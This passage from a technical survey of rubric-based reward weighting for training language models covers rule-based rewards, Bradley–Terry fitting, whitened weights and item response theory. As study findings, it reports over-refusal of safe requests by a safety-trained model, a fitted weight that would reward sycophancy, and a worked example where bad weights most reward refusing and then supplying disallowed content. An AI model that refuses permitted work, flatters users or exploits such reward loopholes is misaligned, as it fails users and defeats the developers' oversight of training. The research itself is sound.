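- Activation: 0. The item only applies if the other one holds. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer applies only if the answer gives clinical advice.

Let p_i be the judge's score for item i, between 0 and 1. The adjusted score q_i is

q_i = p_i × product over j of (q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji)

where j runs over the items that item i depends on, and λ_ji is the factor for the link. An item with no prerequisites keeps its original score. The reward is the usual weighted sum with q_i in place of p_i, divided by the positive weights.

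In the earlier medicine example, answer B explained how to calculate the dose but got the dose wrong, and D explained the calculation without stating a dose. If the correct dose is a strong prerequisite for credit on the calculation, B and D earn 1 point for the calculation instead of 5, while C keeps all 5 because it states the correct dose. With the expert points, B's reward falls from 0.11 to −0.04 and D's from 0.63 to 0.48, while A's and C's rewards don't change. The advantages of A and C, the two answers with the correct dose, now add up to +1.20 instead of +0.80, so training encourages the correct dose more strongly even though its weight is the same.

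If the judge scored the dose 0.6 instead of 0 or 1, the calculation would keep 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of its credit, whereas with a hard gate it would keep either all or none.

The researchers trained two policies with each kind of aggregation, three times each, and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The average score rose from 66.4 with a flat sum to 72.6 with GEAR for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Hard gates on the same links scored 64.0 and 64.1, worse than the flat sum, which uses no links. The gains held up with other graders. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and HealthBench's official set-up, the medical score rose from 55.2 to 61.5.

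Further runs with Qwen2.5-7B show which parts of the method mattered:

| Aggregation | Score on 500 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 |
| Random links | 55.8 |
| Correct links with hard gates | 54.6 |
| Correct links, one factor for all | 60.4 |
| GEAR | 62.9 |

The random links matched the real ones in number and type, so the gain depends on linking the right items. Some of the gain came from stating the dependencies. Writing the same conditions into the wording of the items while keeping the flat sum raised the average over both policies and all three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3.

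GEAR also reduces credit that an answer deserves. Where the judge considered both an item and its prerequisite met, the item kept only 27% of its credit on average, compared with 19% under hard gates. Credit probably falls this far because uncertain scores multiply along a chain of links. On cases that people labelled, GEAR kept 65% of the credit. In practice, the method shifts weight from dependent items to their prerequisites, even in good answers.

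Its links can only reduce an item's influence. They can't express that either of two pieces of advice would be enough, or that two recommendations exclude each other. People checked 180 of the links and judged 92% valid, but nobody counted the links that the model missed. An item with a missing link earns full credit, as it would in a flat sum.

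## Weights fitted to ranked answers

In the schemes described so far, a person or a language model decides how important each item is. A program can instead work out the weights from sets of answers ranked from best to worst. A judge marks the answers against the rubric, and the program searches for the weights that put them in the same order. The resulting weights reproduce whatever went into the rankings, including preferences that the developers never meant to reward.

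In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used this method at OpenAI to teach chatbots when to refuse a request and how to word the refusal.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues started with a reward model, a neural network that had learned to score answers from people's judgements of helpfulness. Those judgements covered no unsafe requests. When a request called for a refusal, the model's scores didn't separate perfect refusals from bad refusals or from harmful answers. The researchers therefore added a rubric score, which they call a rule-based reward:

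total reward = helpfulness score + sum_j w_j f_j

where f_j is a feature of the answer, usually the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer meets item j. They built it as follows:

1. They sorted requests by the response each should get. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who mentions self-harm gets a soft refusal, which is more sympathetic. For safe requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, the model should comply.
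2. They wrote yes-or-no items, which they call propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" or "Uses language that is insulting".
3. They grouped the items into five classes of answer, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and used the probability of each class as an extra feature. This gave 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.
4. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of different quality on instruction. For a hard refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content.
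5. A program ranked the four answers by applying the company's written policy to the items.
6. An optimiser searched for the weights that gave the total reward the same ranking.

The rankings therefore contain no human preferences, which enter only through the helpfulness score. People did write the policy and label 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the judge's instructions.

The optimiser minimises the hinge loss, which for one pair of answers is

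max(0, 1 − (reward of better answer − reward of worse answer))

For each pair of answers, the loss is zero if the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the other. Otherwise, the loss is the number of points by which the lead falls short of 1. The weights are chosen to minimise the average loss over all pairs. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### A fit with three answers

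Suppose a user asks for something that calls for a hard refusal. The reward model scores a good refusal at 0.2, a judgmental refusal at 0.6 and an answer with disallowed content at 1.5, the reverse of the right order. The three rubric items are "refuses", "judgmental" and "disallowed".

With all weights at zero, the three pairs have losses of 1.4, 2.3 and 1.9. The loss falls to zero with weights of 0 on "refuses", −1.4 on "judgmental" and −3.3 on "disallowed". The last two columns show the advantages if these answers formed a GRPO rollout group. (Mu and colleagues trained with PPO, but the direction of the push would be the same.)

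| Answer | Helpfulness score | Total after fitting | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good refusal | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.04 | +1.22 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| Disallowed content | 1.5 | −1.8 | +1.35 | −1.22 |

The reward model scores disallowed content 1.3 higher than a good refusal, so 1.3 of the −3.3 weight only cancels that error. The other 2.0 puts the answer two ranks below the refusal, with a gap of 1 per rank. Similarly, 0.4 of the penalty for judgmental language corrects the reward model, and 1.0 puts the answer one rank lower.

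A fitted weight therefore measures how much correction this reward model needs, not how bad a fault is. If another reward model scored the three answers 1.5, 0.4 and −1.0, all three weights could be zero, even though disallowed content would be just as harmful.

Keeping the old weights with a new reward model can also fail. Suppose the new model ranks the answers as before but gives scores three times as large: 0.6, 1.8 and 4.5. With the old weights, the totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.2, so the answer with disallowed content again gets the highest total. Refitting gives weights of −2.2 for "judgmental" and −5.9 for "disallowed".

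Fitting also adapts the weights to the judge, because the features are the judge's probabilities. The smallest judge that Mu and colleagues tried marked only 44% of items correctly on average. Even so, after fitting, the total reward ranked the ideal answer too low in only 5% of comparisons for hard refusals, though the figure for safe requests was 33%. With the largest judge, the two error rates were 0.3% and 1.5%.

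### The 2024 results

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One was trained only for helpfulness. Another also learned from safety examples that human annotators had ranked, and the third used the rule-based reward. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each answer graded them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

| Training | Avoids disallowed content | Doesn't refuse safe requests | F1 |
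|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety data was the safest, but it refused about 15% of safe requests, including one for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Training with the rule-based reward lowered safety by 2.7 points but removed most of these refusals. F1 treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, so a developer who cares much more about disallowed content could reasonably prefer the model trained on human data.

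The lead over helpfulness-only training is less certain, at 1.3 points with a standard error of about 1.1. The evidence is clearer on a harder test, which used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The rule-based model avoided disallowed content in 96.0% of answers, compared with 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model and 99.8% for the model trained on human data.

The first version of the human-data baseline refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the ranked sets for safe requests contained a refusal that annotators had marked as bad, so the reward model's training data held little evidence that refusing could be wrong. The researchers added more bad refusals and retrained the baseline, and the results above are for the corrected version. Any method that fits weights to rankings also depends on which answers the rankings include.

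### Fitted against hand-set weights

An appendix to the paper describes two runs with weights set by hand. The weights were 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for an acceptable answer with poor style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical answer, and −1 for disallowed content. One run used these values directly and the other multiplied them by ten.

The next table gives the automatic grades for smaller models, which used about 0.5% of the computing power of the large one. (The paper's list of raw results seems to have two column headings swapped, so the columns here follow its text.)

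| Reward | Avoids disallowed content | Doesn't refuse safe requests | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness only, after imitating the ideal answers | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 92.3 |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |

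The two rewards differed most in their effect on refusal style. Imitating the ideal answers brought it to 56% before any reinforcement learning. Further training on the helpfulness score alone reduced it to 0%, while training with the fitted reward raised it to 77%.

The two hand-set runs show that the overall size of the weights matters here, unlike in a reward made only of rubric items. The helpfulness score stays the same size, so larger weights give the rubric relatively more influence. With the smaller weights, the three answers in the worked example would total 1.2, 0.27 and 0.5, and disallowed content would still score higher than the judgmental refusal. With the larger weights, the totals would be 10.2, −2.7 and −8.5, and the helpfulness score would have little effect.

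No run isolates the effect of fitting. The hand-set weights applied only to the five classes and were the same for every type of request, while the fitted reward also used the individual items. The fitted reward's advantage in F1 is about 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.2, and the hand-set versions were safer. The raw results also include a run labelled "RBR-FixedOpt-PPO", with an F1 of 89.5, but the paper never explains it. A fair test would keep every feature, give each a weight of equal size with the right sign, and choose the overall scale on held-out rankings.

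### Bradley–Terry loss

The hinge loss suits rankings that follow from written rules, because a rule gives the same order every time. Human preferences are noisier. If ten people compare two answers, seven might prefer one and three the other. The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the usual basis for training reward models. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

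P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 to 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. When r is a weighted sum of verdicts, minimising this loss is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' verdicts.

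Bradley–Terry weights reflect how consistently judges prefer answers that meet an item, but hinge-loss weights do not. For pairs of answers that differ on only one item, if judges prefer the answer that meets the item 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry weight is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the weight is 2.2. The hinge loss gives a weight of 1 in both cases, because any majority raises the weight to the margin.

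When the judges always agree, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so there is no best value unless the program also penalises large weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) finds the weights by linear programming when preferences are free of noise and by fitting a Bradley–Terry model when they aren't. The paper concerns reinforcement learning in general rather than language models.

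Either loss requires the same items to appear in many comparisons. Mu and colleagues met this condition because all hard refusals shared one list of items. They found that about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. Under Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per predictor, 18 to 23 features would require 270 to 460 cases. The two estimates are similar, although each prompt supplied several pairs.

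HealthBench rubrics don't meet the condition, because physicians wrote most items for a single conversation. Four ranked answers to one prompt give at most six pairs, too few to set a dozen weights. One could instead fit a single weight for each importance tier and use it in every rubric, or train a network to calculate weights from the verdicts. Fan and colleagues trained such a network with the hinge loss from the OpenAI work, but they tested its weights only on ranking, not in training.

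*Auto-Rubric* (2025) uses preference data to choose which items belong in the rubric rather than to weight them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns one user's weights from a small number of choices, but the weights apply to reward functions learned from data rather than rubric items. The system uses these weights to adapt its outputs without retraining the model.

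### Fitting weights to a constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted weights for a much broader rubric and then used them to train models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, covering matters such as honesty, harm and overly harsh feedback. Many items rarely came up in their test prompts, so they fitted weights for only 89.

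The models to be trained, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of candidate answers on the rubric items and also ranked the answers using the constitution as a guide. A linear reward fitted to those rankings gave the starting item weights.

For each training prompt, a program picked the candidate with the highest reward, and the researchers trained the model to imitate it instead of using reinforcement learning. Training uses only the top answer, so the size of its lead has no effect.

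The main experiments changed one or two weights by hand and left the rest unchanged. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful but also more harmful. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments moved their political answers in the expected direction, including on topics left out of training, and had little effect on harmfulness. These results show that changing a weight in a large linear reward can control the corresponding behaviour. The main experiments didn't compare fitted starting weights with equal or hand-set ones, so they don't show that fitted weights are better.

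The constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to suit the user's opinion, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward would have encouraged it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because sycophancy had its own item, the researchers could see the error and replace the weight with a penalty. After training, the models' ratings of a poem or an argument depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

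Some of the effect remained even with a heavy penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to marking errors, since a sycophantic answer can still win if the judge doesn't notice the sycophancy. They suggest averaging several rounds of marking.

They also tried a fit that required weights of at least zero for desirable items and at most zero for undesirable ones. The training results were similar. With this constraint, the rankings determine the size of each weight but can't give it the wrong sign. It would have kept Gemma's sycophancy weight at or below zero even if nobody had noticed the problem.

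### Preferences for length and style

An unwanted preference is harder to spot when the rubric has no item for it. Suppose raters like answers that say when to see a doctor, with a true Bradley–Terry weight of 0.5. They also like long answers, with a weight of 1.0. Of the answers that give the advice, 80% are long, compared with 20% of the rest. If the fit includes only the advice item, its weight comes out at 1.03, about twice the true value, because it also includes some of the raters' preference for length.

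Adding length as a separate feature solves this. The fit then gives 0.5 to the advice and 1.0 to length, and the developer can set the length weight to zero before training. Otherwise, the policy would learn the raters' preference for longer answers.

Surface features help predict human choices. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) tested ten models on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74. With added information about the answer's length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, the best score was 0.84. The study added all four signals at once, and each had only a weak effect alone, so the gain doesn't measure how much people like long answers.

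Weights that predict the rankings better can be worse at measuring quality if the rankings are biased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) studied biased admissions scores. Models with access to all the available information predicted these scores best, but models restricted to rubric items came closest to the applicants' true quality.

Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern when they added gender bias to their ranking data for job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the bias increased, while policies trained with the rubric reward changed little. The rubric's item for treating people differently by gender doesn't record which gender benefits, so no weight on it could directly reward a stereotype.

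Human annotators can also apply a preference that isn't in their instructions. In one of the OpenAI experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Weights fitted to those rankings would have rewarded any item about providing a phone number.

### Correlated items and unstable weights

The worked example has more than one solution. Among its three answers, the two that refuse are exactly the two without disallowed content, so the rankings constrain only the difference between the weights on "refuses" and "disallowed". That difference must be at least 3.3 when the weight on "judgmental" is −1.4. The table compares three sets of weights, in the order "refuses", "judgmental", "disallowed". It also includes two answers that weren't in the fit, with assumed helpfulness scores.

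| Answer | Helpfulness score | 0, −1.4, −3.3 | 1.65, −1.4, −1.65 | 3.3, −1.4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good refusal | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.85 | 3.50 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.6 | −0.80 | 0.85 | 2.50 |
| Disallowed content | 1.5 | −1.80 | −0.15 | 1.50 |
| New: refuses, then gives the disallowed content | 1.5 | −1.80 | 1.50 | 4.80 |
| New: changes the subject | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All three sets of weights have zero loss on the original answers and would give them identical advantages, but they rank the new answers completely differently. Changing the subject scores highest with the weights on the left, while the top answer with those on the right is to apologise, refuse and then supply the disallowed content anyway.

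Mu and colleagues used weight decay, which favours small weights and would lead to something close to the middle set. They also included illogical answers among the flawed ones, so their fit had evidence against changing the subject. But their features overlap by design, because the program calculates the five class probabilities from items that also appear separately. No single weight therefore reliably measures the importance of its item.

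This also matters when items overlap only partly. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two items makes the variance of each fitted weight about five times as large as for unrelated items, though their combined weight remains stable. Fitting to a second set of rankings could therefore move most of the weight from one item to the other while hardly changing the reward for answers that meet both or neither.

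The same property gives fitted weights an advantage over equal ones. If a rubric writer splits one requirement into two items that always agree, the two share roughly the weight of the original item, because fitting finds the total weight that reproduces the rankings.

An item that never varies in the ranked answers gets no useful weight. *ENCORE* (2025) proves a related result, that a rule whose scores are random with respect to the preferences gets almost no weight under the Bradley–Terry loss. Ignoring such items is reasonable for predicting the rankings but risky for training. If all the ranked answers state the correct dose of a medicine, the fitted weights won't reward a correct dose, and the reward won't discourage the policy from later leaving the dose out. If an expert had assigned ten points to that item, the policy would still lose them for omitting the dose.

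### Answers that the fit never saw

The reported error rates for rule-based rewards come from held-out prompts, but the same process generated the answers in both the fitting data and the test data. Whenever the judge didn't find the intended fault in an answer, that process sampled another. Answers that are difficult to mark were therefore less likely to reach either set, so the error rate on the policy's own answers could be higher.

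The policy's answers also drift away from the ranked answers during training, because the policy learns to write whatever the reward favours. An answer that refuses and then complies might be absent from the ranked examples and become common after a few hundred updates. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that choosing from a fixed set of candidates avoids this optimisation pressure, so their results don't show how fitted weights would behave in reinforcement learning. The OpenAI runs provide some evidence, since the policy's answers received better human grades after it was trained directly on a fitted reward.

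Fitting is easy to repeat during training. A developer could sample answers from the current policy every few hundred steps, rank them by the same written rules, and refit the weights if the error rate had risen. With human rankings, the developer would have to collect new judgements each time.

Changing the weights doesn't help if no rubric item covers the problem. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by adding items during training, based on comparisons between pairs of answers. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

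## Weights estimated from the items and verdicts

Fitting weights to rankings requires ranked answers, but other methods need only the rubric and a judge. Most of these calculate the weights from how the judge's verdicts vary and overlap across unranked answers. One instead asks a language model to compare the importance of the items.

### Whitened weights for overlapping items

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A language model drafts a rubric from eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet an item, the model splits that item into narrower ones. RRD discards new items that repeat existing ones or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

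Items that come from splitting tend to overlap. RRD reduces the double counting with the weights

w = Σ^(−1/2) 1

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and 1 is a column of ones. The diagonal of Σ contains each item's variance, and the other entries contain the covariance of each pair of items. Multiplying the verdicts by Σ^(−1/2), a step called whitening, turns them into uncorrelated scores with equal variance. The formula adds up these scores with equal weights.

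The formula comes from a bound on the probability that the rubric prefers the worse of two answers:

exp(−(sum_j w_j μ_j)² / (2 wᵀΣw))

Here μ_j is how strongly item j favours the better answer on average, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the weighted errors. The weights Σ^(−1) μ minimise the bound, but estimating μ requires labelled answers. Shen and colleagues therefore assume there is no reason to expect one score to carry a stronger signal than another after whitening.

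Suppose a rubric for back pain has three items, which check whether a response says when to see a doctor, describes symptoms that need medical attention, and suggests gentle exercise. The verdicts on all three have the same variance. The first two items are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to them.

| Weights | Each near-duplicate | Exercise | Pair's share of weight | Pair's share of reward variance |
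|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% | 79% |
| Whitened, Σ^(−1/2) 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 59% | 67% |
| Full inverse, Σ^(−1) 1 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 51% | 51% |

If a single item replaced the pair, it would have 50% of both the weight and the variance. Whitening therefore removes only about half the double counting. The full inverse removes nearly all of it, but is more sensitive to errors in the estimated covariances.

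Whitening can also penalise a useful item. Suppose five items check for unrelated details, each found in half of all answers, and a sixth item is met when an answer includes at least three of those details. The formula gives the sixth item a negative weight, about −0.28 times the weight of each other item, because the sixth overlaps with all five. RRD's reward assumes that weights are never negative, so a program would have to set this one to zero.

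Σ in the bound is the covariance of the items' errors, but unlabelled answers can be used to estimate only the covariance of the verdicts. Two items may agree because they repeat each other or because good answers tend to meet both, and whitening lowers their weights in either case. Estimating Σ also takes many answers. With only eight, the covariance matrix of 20 items has no inverse, so the method needs either more answers or an adjustment that makes the matrix invertible.

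### Results with whitened weights

Shen and colleagues compared equal weights, weights assigned by a language model and whitened weights on RRD rubrics. The first two result columns show how often each judge picked the better answer on JudgeBench. The remaining columns show scores after training on 4,000 prompts from real conversations. BiGGen Bench tests general assistant skills.

| Weights | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 405B | BiGGen, Qwen3-4B | BiGGen, Llama 8B | HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard, Llama 8B |
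|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 61.1 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Model-assigned | 72.4 | 63.5 | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| Whitened | 73.3 | 64.8 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Whitened weights did best in every column, but using a rubric mattered more than how its items were weighted. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 55.6% without a rubric to 70.0% with an equally weighted RRD rubric and 73.3% with whitened weights. The 0.9-point lead of whitened weights over model-assigned weights amounts to only about three of the 350 pairs tested.

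Whitening helped more when RRD kept splitting items for longer. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell to 66.3% with equal weights but stayed at 73.1% with whitened ones, as one would expect if the additional items were mostly redundant.

In training, whitening scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than equal weights, but these results have no error bars. For Qwen3-4B on HealthBench Hard, instruction following rose from 49.5 with equal weights to 64.3 with whitened ones, and completeness rose from 54.9 to 71.7. These gains are hard to reconcile with an overall gain of 1.6 points. For Llama, the same two scores rose by only 5.5 and 1.7 points. The scoring must also differ from that of Ye and colleagues, because the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 55.9% here, while they gave the much larger Qwen3-32B only 0.147 on the same benchmark before training.

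Independent results are mixed. In the comparison described earlier, Qian and colleagues found no consistent gain from whitened weights over importance ratings, but *Not All Criteria Matter* found gains over equal weights on six benchmarks.

### Entropy and unreliable rules

*ENCORE* instead looks at how the ratings on each rule are distributed. Entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −sum_v q_v log q_v

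where q_v is the fraction of answers that receive rating v. Entropy is zero when every answer gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule k is

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / sum_j exp(−H_j/τ)

so a rule with more evenly spread ratings counts for less. The setting τ controls the strength of the effect and is 2 by default.

In one study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. A rule's accuracy was how often it gave the higher rating to the answer that people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between the entropy of a rule's ratings and its accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

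The paper explains this pattern with the earlier theorem that Bradley–Terry fitting gives almost no weight to a rule whose ratings are unrelated to people's preferences, because changing that weight barely affects the fit. But the paper's term for such a rule, "maximally entropic", confuses the entropy of the ratings with their lack of relation to preferences. Suppose every preferred answer meets a yes-or-no rule and every rejected answer fails it. Half of the verdicts are 1, so the entropy is as high as possible, although the rule predicts every preference. A rule that every answer meets has zero entropy and predicts nothing.

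High entropy can therefore come from an unreliable rule or from real differences between answers. Having the judge mark each answer several times would separate the two:

total entropy = average entropy of repeated verdicts on the same answer + information that the verdict gives about the answer

If the judge gives random verdicts on an item, all of the entropy is in the first term. If half the answers meet an item and the judge marks each answer consistently, all of the entropy is in the second term. This item may be difficult for the policy, but it is reliable and useful for training. ENCORE would give it the same weight as the item with random verdicts.

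*ENCORE* tested its weights in a reward model but didn't use them to train a policy. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better answer, its weights gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. About three-quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another base model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but most of that gain came from a different task, recognising when a request is safe to answer.

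The effect would be smaller on an ordinary rubric. With yes-or-no verdicts, natural logarithms and τ = 2, the largest possible weight is 1.41 times the smallest. Rozeboom's formula suggests that such weights would barely change the ranking of answers on a long rubric.

### Rubric Response Theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question suggests more ability than a correct answer to an easy one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* applies it to rubrics in a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT). The probability that an answer of quality z meets item j is

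P_j = Φ(a_j (z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The item's difficulty, b_j, is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting it. Its discrimination, a_j, determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. For an item with b = 1 and a = 1, an answer of quality 0 has a 16% chance of passing and one of quality 2 has an 84% chance.

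RRT turns the verdicts into a reward as follows:

1. A small network reads the prompt and each item's text and predicts the item's difficulty and discrimination.
2. The judge marks the answers.
3. For each answer, the program finds the quality that best explains all the verdicts together. It starts from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution centred on zero.
4. GRPO uses this estimated quality as the reward.
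5. The program updates the network with the new verdicts, so the item estimates keep up with the policy.

Consider a rubric with three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1. If every discrimination is 1 and quality has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, the rewards are:

| Items met | Equal-weight reward | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.07 |
| Easy | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Medium | 0.33 | −0.37 |
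| Hard | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Easy and hard | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 1.07 |

Harder items don't always count for more. An answer that meets only the hard item gets the highest reward among answers that meet one item. But an answer that fails only the easy item gets the lowest reward among those that meet two, because an unexpected failure is strong evidence of low quality. These differences in reward depend on the shape of the normal curve. With the logistic curve that many educational tests use, answers that meet the same number of items would get the same reward whenever the items' discriminations are equal.

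In effect, each item's weight depends on the answer. For an answer of a given quality, the weights that best detect small differences in quality are proportional to

a_j φ(u_j) / (P_j (1 − P_j))

where u_j = a_j (z − b_j) and φ is the standard normal density. The paper proves that no fixed weights are best at every level of quality if the items' difficulties or discriminations differ.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B once with each reward on four datasets. On average, the policy met 1.7 percentage points more rubric items with RRT than with an ordinary weighted sum. For the medical and science datasets, they also sorted each dataset's items into four bands by their difficulty for the untrained policy. RRT beat ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands, including all the medium, hard and very hard ones.

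The overall gain didn't carry over to the other two policies. RRT scored 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points above it with Llama-3.1-8B. The clearest benefit for all three policies was shorter answers. RRT reduced the median answer length on every dataset, by an average of 11% to 48% depending on the policy.

The network's predictions appear to account for most of the improvement in scores. When the researchers calculated difficulty from observed pass rates and set every discrimination to 1, the policy met about as many items as with ordinary GRPO. Using the network's predictions without updating them raised the score by 1.0 to 1.2 points, and updating them added another 0.5 points.

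### When one quality is not enough

RRT assumes that all items measure one underlying quality. Every item must become easier to meet as quality rises, and among responses of equal quality, the verdict on one item must not help predict the verdict on another.

This assumption fails when answers that meet one item tend to miss another. In the earlier medicine example, the answers with headings and storage advice were the ones that omitted the dose, so no single quality can make all three items more likely at once. The model has to treat at least one item as a poor measure of quality, probably the dose, because the other two tend to be met together. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* suggests using several quality scores for rubrics with such trade-offs.

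Near-duplicate items also violate the assumption, because RRT counts them as independent evidence. Whitening treats agreement between items as redundancy, while RRT treats it as a sign that the items measure quality well. Which is right depends on why the items agree, and that can't be determined from the verdicts alone.

The researchers tested the assumption on their own data. Estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of items, and most of the rest was between items with similar wording. This suggests that one quality score is a reasonable approximation for these rubrics, but that near-duplicate items still need separate treatment.

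Another test predicted each verdict from the answer's other verdicts. The predictions scored only 66% at separating answers that met an item from answers that failed it, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well. The items therefore share some quality, but much of the variation in each item's verdicts is specific to that item.

### Comparing items in pairs

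None of these statistics directly measures how much an item matters to the user. *Not All Criteria Matter* asks a language model, usually GPT-4.1, to judge importance by comparing two items at a time:

1. The model sees the prompt and the whole rubric, and says which of two items is more important or that neither is. It compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.
2. If both comparisons favour the same item, the program records a ratio of α to 1 in its favour. Otherwise, it records a tie.
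3. The program finds weights whose ratios fit the recorded ones as a whole, using the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios.
4. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them after seeing its earlier reasons. The program keeps the new set only if it is more consistent.

Suppose the model ranks the dose of a medicine above the calculation in importance, and both above headings. With α = 3, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. If it instead ranked the dose above the calculation, the calculation above headings and headings above the dose, all three weights would be equal.

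The next table shows how often each set of weights gave the better answer in a pair the higher score. All the sets used the same rubrics and verdicts. The tier weights use the essential, important and optional labels from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Equal | Tiers | Whitened | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
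| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 76.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Pairwise weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Tiers achieved about half that gain on average with far fewer queries. The researchers chose α separately for each benchmark, which could favour their method, but accuracy changed little once α was at least 2.

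They also trained three Qwen policies with GRPO. Compared with equal weights, pairwise weights raised BiGGen scores by 2.0 to 3.3 points. On AlpacaEval, which compares a policy's answers with another model's, the length-corrected win rate rose by 2.7 to 4.5 points. These are among the clearest gains from fixed importance weights in training, but the results have no error bars and don't show which rubric items improved.

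The number of comparisons grows with the square of the rubric's length. A 10-item rubric needs 90 queries and a 30-item rubric needs 870, but the program runs them only once per prompt. According to the paper, the model may also lack the knowledge to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare.

### Why statistics do not measure importance

A safety item that guards against a rare but serious mistake can look uninformative. Suppose 98% of answers avoid recommending an overdose and 50% meet a formatting item. The table gives the overdose item's weight relative to the formatting item's, assuming the two items are unrelated and, for RRT, both have a discrimination of 1. The last row uses the variance of the verdicts, which some schemes use to update weights during training.

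| Quantity | Formula | Overdose item relative to formatting |
|---|---|---|
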